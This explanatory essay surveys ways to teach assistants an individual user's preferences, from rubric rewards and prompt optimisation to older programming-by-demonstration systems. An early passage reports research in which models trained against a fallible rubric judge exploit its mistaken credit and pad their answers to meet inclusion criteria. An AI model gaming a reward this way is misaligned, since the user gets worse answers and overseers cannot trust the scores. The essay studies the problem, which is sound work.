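Draft A wins easily, although the student chose B for its correct date. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general problem with weighted sums: an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss on easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit only when it meets all of them. But strict grouping makes rewards rarer. An answer with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of seven criteria will meet all seven only 21 percent of the time.

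*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality. The method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary rubric training across four sets of tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the harder medical and scientific criteria. It assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, which won't hold when warmth and brevity conflict.

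The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion, and training will reinforce answers that earn credit by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Early in training on medical tasks, all three rejected the credit for 39 percent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With a stronger judge in training, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

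Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward and to evaluate their models, so some of their gains on HealthBench may come from the same kind of error. The multiple-choice results are safer because each question has a correct option.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, evaluators who followed the rubric preferred the trained model, but evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which a model can do by writing more.

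Training with rubrics doesn't have to make answers longer. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on prompts with four to nine expert-written criteria each. Its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its answers became 33 percent shorter. The gains were largest for style, phrasing and format, while some problems with content and facts remained. The researchers tested the model on only 81 prompts and had also used those prompts to choose its best version, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

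### Who writes the criteria

A rubric written for one prompt applies less widely than a principle. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that such rubrics are often too specific to reuse. The student's next email would need new criteria, and because training uses so many prompts, a model usually writes them.

To test how well models write rubrics, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58 percent of the time, and human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. Models often missed requirements that the prompt implied but didn't state, such as including rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people or avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's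 grandparents.

That gap soon narrowed. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) argues that models had been writing criteria that described a good answer instead of criteria that separated good answers from bad ones. Its method scored 82.8 percent on the same test, compared with 83.1 percent for human rubrics.

But those human rubrics contain only what people could agree on from the prompt. Two annotators worked separately on each rubric, and a senior reviewer then removed anything subjective. A model that matches these rubrics can work out that elderly walkers need to rest, but it cannot know that this student dislikes pleasantries without feedback from her.

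### Turning feedback into principles

People find it hard to work out what they dislike about an answer and then phrase it as an instruction for future answers. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), in *ConstitutionMaker*, built a tool at Google to help with both steps. It shows three possible replies from a chatbot, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite one. A language model then converts the feedback into a principle, which the user can edit. The tool adds the principle to the chatbot's prompt without changing any weights, though the researchers suggest that developers could also use such principles to produce training data.

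This tool might turn the student's complaint that the draft is "too formal" into the rule "When writing to my advisor, leave out stock pleasantries." The new rule is more detailed than "be warm" and applies to only one reader.

Fourteen technology workers spent 20 minutes writing principles with the full tool and 20 minutes without its feedback features. They wrote an average of 6.8 principles with the features and 4.4 without them, and 12 of the 14 preferred the full tool. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of turning feedback into principles at 5.9 with the features and 3.9 without them, and the mental effort at 3.0 with them and 5.2 without. The ratings and preferences are self-reported, and the study didn't independently measure whether the chatbots improved.

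The participants preferred the least demanding kinds of feedback. Of the 95 principles they produced with the tool, 40 came from praise, 28 from criticism and only 13 from rewriting, which people found cumbersome. In 37 of the 40 cases of praise, they selected a reason the model suggested. One participant knew he disliked an answer but couldn't explain why until he read the suggestions. Such suggestions can help people express a tacit preference, but they may also lead people to accept a plausible reason that wasn't their own.

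Participants still had difficulty writing rules with the right scope. Without the tool, they often wrote rules that were too vague to have any effect, such as "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences." With the tool, the rules were occasionally too narrow. One participant praised a travel chatbot for asking about his budget, and the resulting principle made it ask only about budget. Rules could also conflict. Another participant, working without the tool, told a chatbot to give at least ten recommendations and later to give only one, and it alternated between the two. Some participants doubted that written rules were the best way to control every aspect of a chatbot's behavior, and one suggested a slider for length.

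In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people what a preference model has inferred from their choices. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth for films. The researchers then locate each dimension in the preference model's numerical representation. After a person picks a film, the system can display statements about how much they like humour or action, and the person can correct them. This reduces uncertainty about which feature of the chosen option mattered.

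The researchers tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model could predict each choice from the others. With no corrections, restricting the model to the ten named dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. Ten unnamed dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well as the named ones on films and slightly worse on dilemmas. Most of the gain probably comes from choosing useful dimensions, but naming them made the model readable without reducing accuracy.

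Corrections brought smaller and less consistent gains. When people could only keep or remove each statement, accuracy rose by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve for films. When they could adjust the strength of each preference, it rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is the student's situation.

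People preferred the corrected descriptions of their tastes in every case, including the one where the corrections didn't make predictions more accurate. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a written principle describes what they will choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues also didn't test the method with people on chatbot answers. The dimensions the method found for chatbot answers included conciseness and emotional resonance, which are close to the student's "concise and warm". But all 15 dimensions together captured only 6 percent of the variation between answers, compared with 15 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines.

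## Prompts, and what end-user programming shows about writing instructions

Developers can turn written principles into training data, but most people who want a different answer just type an instruction and read the response. Like developers, they have trouble putting a preference into words. Researchers had studied a similar problem for decades before chatbots, because millions of people with no training in programming were already writing instructions for computers.

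### Programming for oneself

Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, define end-user programming as programming mainly for one's own use. Examples include a teacher writing spreadsheet formulas to track her students' marks and a photographer writing a short script to apply the same filters to a hundred pictures. Other people record macros, which replay a series of commands. The survey cites a projection that in 2012 over 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases in their jobs, while fewer than 3 million would be professional programmers.

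A prompt can be a program too. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) uses a definition by which people program whenever they specify behaviour that will occur later, instead of working directly on the thing. Under this definition, the student isn't programming when she asks for one short email, but she is when she writes a standing instruction about all her emails, because she has to write it before she sees the emails it will affect.

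Nardi (1993) popularized the term "end-user programming" in *A Small Matter of Programming*. Drawing on interviews with 11 spreadsheet users and 24 users of computer-aided design software, she concluded that people readily learn a formal language when its operations match their own work. To add up eight cells, a spreadsheet user writes SUM(C1:C8), whereas a conventional programming language would require a loop and named variables. Nardi and Miller (1990), in *The spreadsheet interface*, found that most of the spreadsheet users needed fewer than ten such functions and that none complained about the formula language.

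Nardi thought ordinary conversation was a poor model for instructing computers, because so much of its meaning depends on the setting. Someone might say "That's a nice one" to praise a lettuce in a shop or a gruesome costume at a Halloween party. Language models now handle this kind of ambiguity easily when the prompt describes the setting. But they can't use context that nobody has given them, such as how well the student knows her advisor.

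People may not know what they want at the start. Nardi and Miller's spreadsheet users often began with only a general goal, such as deciding how much house they could afford, and discovered which variables mattered while building the spreadsheet. One described "false endings", when he thought he had finished but then looked at the result and noticed something he had forgotten.

The 2011 survey describes the same habit in many kinds of end-user programming. People programming for themselves tend to leave requirements unstated, trust their programs too much and fix faults as they come across them, whereas professional developers usually write down their requirements, test cautiously and debug systematically. The survey attributes this difference mainly to priorities, since end users write programs only as a means to some other goal. Their mistakes can still be expensive. An error in a spreadsheet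 formula cost a Texas oil firm millions of dollars in an acquisition.

Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, studied where beginners get stuck when learning Visual Basic.NET, a Microsoft programming system. According to Ko's later paper, *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, more than thirty students could consult teaching assistants about any problem they felt unable to overcome. The assistants recorded each problem and what the student had already tried. All the recorded problems fit into six barriers, each of which has a rough counterpart in prompting.

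| Barrier | Learning Visual Basic | Prompting for an email |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Working out how to sort or search data | Deciding what a good email to the advisor would contain |
| Selection | Finding the code that tracks time | Knowing which qualities to ask for, such as length or order |
| Use | Learning how to start and stop a timer | Wording the request so that it has the intended effect |
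| Coordination | Sending data from one form to another | Getting several instructions to work together |
| Understanding | Guessing why the program misbehaves | Guessing why the draft has the wrong day |
| Information | Gathering evidence to test that guess | Finding out which words in the prompt caused the problem |

A language model lowers the barriers of selection and use, because it accepts almost any wording and can work out for itself how to do the task. It probably raises the barriers of understanding and information, because a programmer can inspect a program line by line, but the student can't usefully inspect the model's weights.

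Ko had built a tool called the Whyline to address those two barriers. Users of Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds, could pick something that happened on the screen and ask why it did, or why something else didn't. The tool answered by tracing the chain of events through the program. In a user study, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight.

### Knowing how much detail to give

Even people who know what they want may not know how to ask for it. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term abstraction matching for choosing the wording and level of detail that will make a system do what the user intends. For example, people can ask for a two-minute timer in many ways, but only a few typically worked with the voice assistants of the time.

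Language models make this easier because they produce a result from nearly any instruction, while an older system might fail to interpret an unfamiliar one. They also make it harder. When an older system failed, the user at least knew there was a problem, but the user of a language model may have no idea how it arrived at the result or how to phrase the next request.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to restate what the system had done in language the user could edit and reuse. They built an add-in for Excel spreadsheets that works as follows:

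1. The user types a request in ordinary language.
2. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns the request into a short Python program. The add-in runs the program and shows the result, but not the code.
3. A separate, rule-based program analyses the code and translates it into plain English steps.
4. The user edits those steps, if necessary, and sends them back as a new request.

In their example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of astronauts, with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She types "calculate average mission length", and some of the results are blank. The restated steps show that the program divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appears in the list of missions. That number is zero for astronauts who flew only on other craft. She changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, which gives the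 right number of missions.

The restatement also has to work as an instruction, or the user will learn the wrong way to ask. When Liu and colleagues sent restatements back to Codex, the new code produced the same output as the original about 85 percent of the time.

The researchers tested the add-in on 24 people. Half saw the restatements, and the other half used a version that gave general advice to break the task into steps, specify the kind of output and not rely on background knowledge. Everyone had up to 15 minutes for each of three spreadsheet tasks. The researchers described the tasks in a long-winded way so that participants would have to find their own words.

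The restatements didn't make people faster or more successful. All 24 participants completed every task. Those with restatements took about 33 minutes on average and those with general advice took 28, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in number of attempts, reported mental effort or usability ratings.

The two groups did recover from errors differently. When the model had done only part of a task, people who saw restatements were more likely to recognise this and build on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. On the two more complex tasks, they discarded their wording and started over 3 times, compared with 10 times in the other group. One task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model counted the games played there. A participant saw from the restatement that the model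 had used the "Host City" column and redirected it to "Winner".

These counts are small, and they come from repeated attempts by the same few people. Fourteen of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers. The study is better evidence that restatements help people diagnose a failure than that they improve the final result.

The idea is harder to extend to an email because there is no code to translate. The assistant could summarise its draft as "formal, background first, seminar on Friday", and the student would probably notice the wrong day. But a model's summary of its own answer may leave out whatever produced the stuffy tone. One could adapt Liu and colleagues' check to test for this by using the summary as a new prompt and seeing whether the model writes a similar email.

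### Judging a prompt by one answer

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that guided users through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, and participants could change its behaviour only by changing its prompt. The researchers' tool supported systematic testing, but participants mostly worked opportunistically. They added an instruction, tried it in a conversation and chose their next step based on the result. Some stopped after one success, while others decided after one failure that the model couldn't do what they had asked.

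Participants' experience of giving instructions to people misled them when they wrote prompts. Someone who follows an instruction once has usually understood it and will follow it again, but a model may not do so again, because its answer also depends on the rest of the conversation and often on chance. The same experience led participants to prefer direct instructions to sample dialogue, although examples often work better.

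A single test is weak evidence that an instruction works. If an instruction works 70 percent of the time, one trial will make it look reliable seven times in ten and useless otherwise. To be 95 percent confident that an instruction fails less than a tenth of the time, a person would have to see 29 successes in a row, which is more tests than most people would run for a chatbot, let alone for an email.

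GPT-3 was poor at following instructions by current standards, so some of these failures would no longer occur, but later studies suggest that part of the problem remains. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers at three institutions struggled both to write prompts for code and to edit them when the code was wrong. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then examined whether students struggled because they lacked technical vocabulary or because they did not realise how much information a model needs. It found that missing information mattered more than poor vocabulary, and that students often got stuck making trivial changes to the wording.

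Better models can solve much of the vocabulary problem because they cope with loose phrasing. They can also fill in what any competent reader would infer, as the rapid improvement in model-written rubrics showed. But even a very capable model can't infer the seminar's date if nobody has supplied it. It can ask for facts such as the date, but asking helps less with a preference that the student hasn't yet noticed she has.

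### The case for prompts

A prompt is still usually the right place to start. The student can change a sentence and read a new draft seconds later. If the draft is worse, she can undo the change, whereas a developer who dislikes the result of a training run has to return to an earlier copy of the weights. Anyone can read the instructions in a prompt, although their effect on the model may be less obvious. Prompting also requires no training, so it works with models whose weights the user can't change.

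Quick results also help motivate people. Nardi and Miller thought the greatest advantage of spreadsheets was that beginners had a simple working program after only a few hours. A prompt gives people output almost immediately, so they can discover what they want as they go.

Prompts also suit requests with a narrow scope. "The seminar is on Thursday" should affect only the email being written, so training on it would be pointless and possibly harmful. Training makes more sense for a preference that a user would otherwise have to repeat for months, or one that the user can show but not describe.

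### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

A language model can help a person write the prompt. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which a language model reads records of failed attempts and uses them to revise the prompt, while the underlying model's weights stay fixed.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. It then repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

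1. It picks a prompt from its current pool and tries it on a small batch of tasks.
2. It collects the model's written reasoning, the scores and any text that the scoring process produced, such as an error message from a failed program.
3. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA tries the revision on the same batch. If the average score improves, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

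GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation tasks. During the search, it sometimes builds on other prompts too, because small changes to one good prompt can stop producing improvements. Suppose prompt A has the highest average, but prompt B is the only one that solves two particular tasks. GEPA keeps both as possible starting points and picks between them in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. It skips any prompt that doesn't have the top score on any task. It also skips a prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

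One experiment used a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The revised prompt was about a page long and included instructions to look for information missing from the first search, with examples. In one example, the first document contained the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, so the second search should target the region.

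Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against a group of others. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA did 6 percent better than GRPO on average across six tasks, and up to 20 percent better on individual tasks. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used as few as about 690. Across all benchmarks and both models tested, GEPA improved on the original prompts by 13 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimiser.

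The researchers attribute this efficiency to the richer feedback. A program that fails to compile may earn a reward of zero, which doesn't show where the fault is. The compiler's error message often does, and a language model can use it to change the relevant instruction. Reading the record of an attempt therefore lets the model roughly assign credit to different parts of it.

The comparison doesn't show that prompts can generally replace training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects run GRPO for up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 24,000 may not show its full potential. A page-long prompt also takes more computation to process each time it is used. Later work such as *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) treats improving prompts and other context as an optimisation problem, drawing on older ideas from machine learning.

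GEPA also needs a score, which exists for mathematics or document search but not for whether an email sounds like the student. She could rate some drafts herself, but hardly hundreds. Her comments might be more useful than her ratings, because GEPA can use human graders' written explanations as part of its feedback.

### Correcting a draft instead of specifying one

According to Nardi, end users are often much better at explaining their needs when they have a concrete program to criticise than when they have to work from abstract requirements. In one study she describes, people saw screens from an electronic diary and had to suggest functions for them. The researcher told them to treat the screens as fixed, but they asked for changes to the screens in 38 of their 85 comments. A system that learns from marks, edits or comments on a draft gives users something concrete to criticise, which an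 empty prompt box doesn't.

Reacting to a draft can also narrow a person's attention. In another study that Nardi reports, people evaluating a diary program concentrated on the features it offered and thought less about what they needed. Describing their needs beforehand reduced the effect. An assistant could likewise ask the student what the email has to achieve before showing her a draft. Otherwise she might polish the greeting without noticing that the draft gives the wrong day.

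Misunderstandings will still occur, so Nardi recommended that a system show users its interpretation of their requirements, preferably as a working program they could try. Liu and colleagues' restatements do this in words, and their findings support Tessa Lau's earlier advice to make such systems easy to correct. But a restatement may not be enough for a rule that will apply to many future answers, because people have trouble imagining all the cases the rule covers.

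*Botender* (2025) addresses this by showing online communities that write prompts for shared bots concrete situations they may not have considered. The same approach could work for the student. After she deletes the greeting from the email to her advisor, the assistant could show her the rule it has inferred, "leave out greetings", and an email to a journal editor written under that rule. She would see immediately that the rule was too broad, even if she had never thought to write the exception.

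## Programming by demonstration: inferring a general rule from a few examples

To learn from the student's deleted greeting, an assistant has to infer a general rule from one case. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name programming by demonstration. A person performs a task on an example, and the computer turns a recording of the steps into a program that also handles other cases.

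Macro recorders replay a recording exactly, which is easy to do but doesn't always work. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) gives an example in which a user selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A macro can't select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter, because that requires the rule "select everything after Dear". Either the user has to state that rule or the computer has to guess it.

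### Letting the user state the rule

Pygmalion, which David Canfield Smith completed in 1975, left the generalising to the user. Smith demonstrates it with the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by every smaller one down to 1. The programmer types in 6 and works out the answer on the screen while the system records each step. The first step is to test whether 6 equals 1. It doesn't, but the programmer has to include the test because the finished program will sometimes reach 1. The programmer then shows that when the test fails, the program should multiply 6 by the factorial of 5. Pygmalion runs the unfinished recording on 5, then 4, and so on down to 1, where it has no instructions, so it stops and prompts the programmer for them. The programmer types 1 and shows how to pass the results back up, and the function then works for other numbers too.

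Working with an actual number spares people from imagining what an abstract variable will contain. But when demonstrating how to calculate the factorial of 6, only someone who already thinks like a programmer would test whether 6 equals 1. Smith called Pygmalion a toy system, and its computer ran out of memory while calculating the factorial of 4.

Between 1980 and 1984, Daniel Halbert built SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star office computer that could record what its users did. He wanted office workers to be able to use it. Suppose a user drags a document called "Treaty" out of a folder called "Negotiations". The recording shows which document the user moved, but not why the user chose it, and the program needs that reason to find the right document next time. The user may have wanted the document with that name, the first one in the folder, or every document there in turn. In *SmallStar*,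 Halbert calls the missing information a data description, which the program uses to pick out an object when it runs again.

SmallStar always described a document by its name at first. Users could then open a form and change the description to the first or last document, any document, or one that they would choose each time the program ran. In an earlier version, users entered the description during the recording, which proved distracting. Five people tried SmallStar informally and could usually write a program, sometimes with a little coaching.

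Halbert decided against having the computer guess the user's rule, because examples can fit more than one. If a user deletes the files A.BAS and A1.BAS but keeps LETTER.TXT, the rule could be "files ending in .BAS", "files starting with A", or both. The recording contains only the result, because the user chose the files mentally.

### Letting the computer guess

Cypher's Eager guessed general rules from repeated actions. It ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program for making stacks of on-screen cards. In one example, a user copies the subject lines of messages into a list. She copies words 2 to 3 of the first line on one card, and words 2 to 5 on the next. Eager also receives the number of words on each line, 3 and 5, so it can infer that she is copying everything from the second word to the last.

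When Eager found a pattern, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would select next. If the user selected something else, Eager revised its program. Once the predictions looked right, the user could click the icon to have Eager finish the task.

The green highlights let people check a guess without reading code, but they show only the next step. Cypher points out that a user who expects a program to empty one folder would be shocked if it continued through the whole disk, and correct predictions about the first few files wouldn't reveal that danger.

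Cypher tested Eager on seven people without explaining it to them. Six worked out how to use it, though three of them clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without checking the predictions. All seven were uncomfortable when Eager took control. He then added a mode that paused for approval before each action and made Eager save a copy of anything it was about to change.

### Keeping every rule that fits

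Eager acted on one interpretation at a time. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that keeps every interpretation the examples allow. Together, these interpretations form a version space, which is the set of all rules that the system can express and that fit the examples.

Suppose the student wants to remove her private notes from the chapter before her advisor reads it. Two lines contain notes:

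> The sample [check size] was small.
> Interviews [add dates] took place in May.

She starts at the beginning of the first line, moves the cursor to the first bracket and deletes the note. Then she moves to the second note and deletes it. Many rules could explain where she put the cursor the first time, but most of them don't fit where she put it the second time.

| Possible rule for moving the cursor | Fits the first deletion | Fits the second |
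|---|---|---|
| Go to the 12th character of line 1 | Yes | No |
| Go forward 11 characters | Yes | No |
| Go to just after "sample " | Yes | No |
| Go to the next "[check" | Yes | No |
| Go to the next "[" | Yes | Yes |
| Go to the next "[" followed by a small letter | Yes | Yes |

The two remaining rules work equally well until the program reaches a citation such as "[Nardi 1993]", which the first rule would delete and the second would keep. She can't show which rule she intends by deleting more notes like the first two, so she needs an example that the two rules treat differently.

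SMARTedit can keep track of all the rules that fit without listing each one. After the first deletion, the text she was looking for could be "[", "[c", "[ch" and so on, up to the rest of the chapter, and the system stores only the shortest and longest of these. The text after the cursor begins "[check" the first time and "[add" the second. These share only their first character, so "[" is the one search string left. SMARTedit also stores the rules for each step separately. If six rules fit the cursor movement and ten fit the deletion, 60 programs fit the demonstration, but the system stores only 16 rules.

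SMARTedit then chooses among the remaining candidates using probabilities that its designers set in advance. In one example, a user deleted a comment from a web page that happened to come after the word "sample". For the next comment, SMARTedit first guessed that the cursor should move to just after the letters "ample", because the designers had made five-character search strings the most likely. It gave that position a probability of 36 percent and the correct one 26 percent. The user asked for another guess and accepted it, and by the third comment the correct position had a probability of 93 percent.

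Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks, with one of the researchers giving the demonstrations. In 18 tasks, SMARTedit handled all the remaining cases after one or two examples, although in one of these the researchers specified when an inner loop should stop. The task that needed the most examples took 19, because the 19th was the first irregular one. If that case had come earlier, three examples would have been enough.

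These results are much better than learning theory can guarantee. Lau and colleagues cite a standard bound on the number of examples, m:

$$m > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here |H| is the number of rules the system can express, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of getting a rule with a higher error rate than ε. With 1,000 possible rules, an ε of 10 percent and a δ of 5 percent, the bound is about 100 examples. With a million rules, it is about 170. The bound holds for any rule that fits the examples, however odd. SMARTedit could work with fewer examples because its designers included only rules that make sense for editing text, and put the more likely ones first. The students who tried it didn't want to demonstrate more than one or two cases.

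### What a demonstration leaves out

Henry Lieberman, who edited the 2001 collection *Your Wish Is My Command*, calls generalisation the central problem of the field. Much of the problem lies in data descriptions, which specify the objects a program should act on. Myers (1998), in *Scripting Graphical Applications by Demonstration*, gives them as the main reason macros have repeatedly failed in graphical programs.

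Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, give an example of one action that fits many descriptions. A user draws an arch inside a square and makes the last pillar 40 pixels wide and 120 high. Its width could be "40 pixels", "a third of its height", "the width of the first pillar", "a third of the width of the square", or either of two others they list. All six descriptions give the same drawing for this arch but could give different ones when the user changes its size.

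Demonstrations are also often poor lessons. Cypher and colleagues borrow the term "felicity conditions" from research on teaching, where it means the conditions that a good lesson should meet. One of them is to show all work. If a user wants text to be bold and italic but the example is already bold, she will only make it italic, and the recording won't show that bold matters. Similarly, if the student's email draft is already short, she may not shorten it, so her edits won't show that she cares about length.

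The demonstrations must also be consistent. People may do the same steps in different orders or use different commands for the same result, and a system that compares recordings step by step may miss the repetition. People also make mistakes and select things for no reason. Some systems avoid part of this problem by looking only at results. SMARTedit, for example, ignores the route the cursor took, so overshooting and coming back does no harm.

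Negative examples are very useful in machine learning, but Cypher and colleagues point out that it is hard for a user to demonstrate that they chose an object because it is not red. A user who picks a blue object might do so because it is blue, because it is not red, or for a reason unrelated to colour. Eager got a few negative examples indirectly, by treating each prediction the user rejected as an example of what not to do.

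Even a simple intention can take more than one demonstration. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers considers an action that should switch a setting to its opposite. The user has to demonstrate it once with the setting on and once with it off, because a single demonstration could also mean "always turn on" or "always turn off". Choosing "toggle" from a menu would probably be quicker.

### Adding words and pointing

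A sentence can express a rule such as "not red" when actions can't. David Maulsby tested this with Turvy, a simulated assistant that learned from demonstrations and spoken hints. A researcher hidden behind a screen played Turvy, following rules about what it could infer and which words it could recognise. Maulsby reports in *The Turvy Experience* that four people in a pilot and eight in the main experiment taught Turvy to reformat a bibliography.

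Turvy could recognize punctuation, capitals and fonts, but not authors or titles. When one user selected "van Lehn", Turvy asked why, and she replied, "Because these two words make up his last name." A person would have understood, but Turvy needed a pattern it could search for, such as a lowercase word before the surname. Users gradually learned to talk in those terms, mostly by copying the way Turvy described its own actions.

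Maulsby had expected people to point at the relevant parts of the text, but they hardly ever did. When Turvy asked "What's different about this case?", the question often confused them. Proposing a guess worked much better. Users then almost always replied with the right feature, even when Turvy's guess hadn't mentioned it. *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent Through Wizard of Oz* (1992), another account of the experiment, concludes that such assistants can't rely on people to identify critical features without prompting.

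Some of the information missing from a demonstration isn't visible anywhere. In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, McDaniel notes that a chess bishop's appearance doesn't show that it can move only diagonally. People who give demonstrations know such facts and may assume they are obvious. McDaniel's system, Gamut, let people build games by demonstration and gave them ways to show such facts on the screen. To show how a spaceship moves, the user draws an arrow for its speed and direction, moves the ship to the end of the arrow, and highlights the arrow to mark it as important. The arrow doesn't appear in the finished game. Cima, an earlier system by Maulsby, also let users mark an object as irrelevant.

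McDaniel thinks the hard part remains even with hints, because the user still has to know how the behaviour should work. If the user doesn't, the system won't be able to infer it. For the student, a hint might be a highlighted greeting with the comment "I see her every day", which explains the deletion far better than the edit alone.

### Why few people used these systems

Lau (2008) wrote in *Why PBD Systems Fail* that none of this technology had become widely used by January 2008. She thought this was partly because it is hard to guess a program from a handful of examples, but her experience with three systems convinced her that usability was also a critical barrier. The systems were SMARTedit; Sheepdog, which learned to repair Windows settings from recordings of experts at work; and CoScripter, which recorded tasks on websites as scripts in plain English.

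A CoScripter script could go wrong halfway through and still report that it had finished successfully, and few users watched closely enough to notice. SMARTedit's failures were more visible. If a user made a mistake in a demonstration, or wanted something the system couldn't express, no rule fitted all the examples, and the only remedy was to start again.

Correcting a learned rule was hard even when the user could see what was wrong with it. SMARTedit's users wanted to directly change an instruction such as "set the font size to 12", but they had to give more examples. With Sheepdog, someone had to record the whole procedure again and retrain the system.

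Users also couldn't read Sheepdog's procedures, which it stored in a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of the likely sequence of steps. They could find out what a procedure would do only by running it. Lau observes that 99 percent accuracy isn't reassuring when the other 1 percent could be destructive, and system administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk.

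People also wanted to automate part of a task and do the rest themselves. Early versions of Sheepdog treated everything on the screen as part of the procedure, so an unexpected instant message could make them fail.

Finally, teaching the system could take longer than doing the job. Lau and colleagues measured this in 2003 with six computer science students. A task needed about 15 repetitions before SMARTedit saved a newcomer any time. For two of the researchers, who knew the system well, one task needed only five. CoScripter's users could reuse other people's scripts, but several complained that finding the right one took longer than doing the task by hand.

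Lau drew these lessons from user studies and informal comments on systems she had helped to build, but she didn't test whether fixing the faults would have attracted more users. CoScripter is a partial test because its scripts were easy to read and edit. Its users still missed errors, so making a program readable isn't enough if users don't read it.

### What carries over to language models

None of these researchers was writing about today's language models, so applying their findings to these models is an inference, and some findings transfer better than others.

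Examples should be almost as ambiguous for language models as they were for earlier systems. Lau found that people rarely give more than a handful of examples, and Shaikh and colleagues aim to work with fewer than ten. Several rules fit the student's deleted greeting and produce the same email, so no model, however capable, can tell from the deletion alone which rule she intends. An email in which she keeps a greeting would rule some of them out. One well-chosen example can be more informative than many similar ones, as in SMARTedit's slowest task.

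When several rules fit the examples, a system needs prior knowledge to choose between them. Cypher and colleagues said that much of the difficulty in inferring intent arose because people read text as language, while their systems lacked basic facts, such as that "Jean Miller" is a person's name. A pretrained language model has a great advantage here because it has learned a vast number of such facts. It would very probably recognise "van Lehn" as a surname without being taught a pattern, and it can rank possible rules by what people usually mean, whereas SMARTedit relied on the length of a search string.

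But this student may not mean what people usually mean. If most people like a polite opening, a model may need more evidence before it drops one for her. SMARTedit's assumptions were cruder, but a user could see that its first guess was wrong and click for the second. Cypher and colleagues also suggested that systems could use knowledge about the individual user. None of the systems they reviewed added what it had learned about a user to its own knowledge. Training a model on one person's examples is a way to do this.

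The older systems were easier to inspect. A CoScripter user could read the script and change a line. A fine-tuned model is closer to Sheepdog in this respect. What it has learned is spread across its weights, so the practical way to find out what it will do is to give it new prompts and read the answers. Contradictory examples are also harder to notice in fine-tuning. They emptied SMARTedit's version space, which was frustrating but showed that something was wrong. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average loss over all the examples, so it tolerates an occasional mistake better, but it produces a model whether or not the examples agree and gives no comparable warning.

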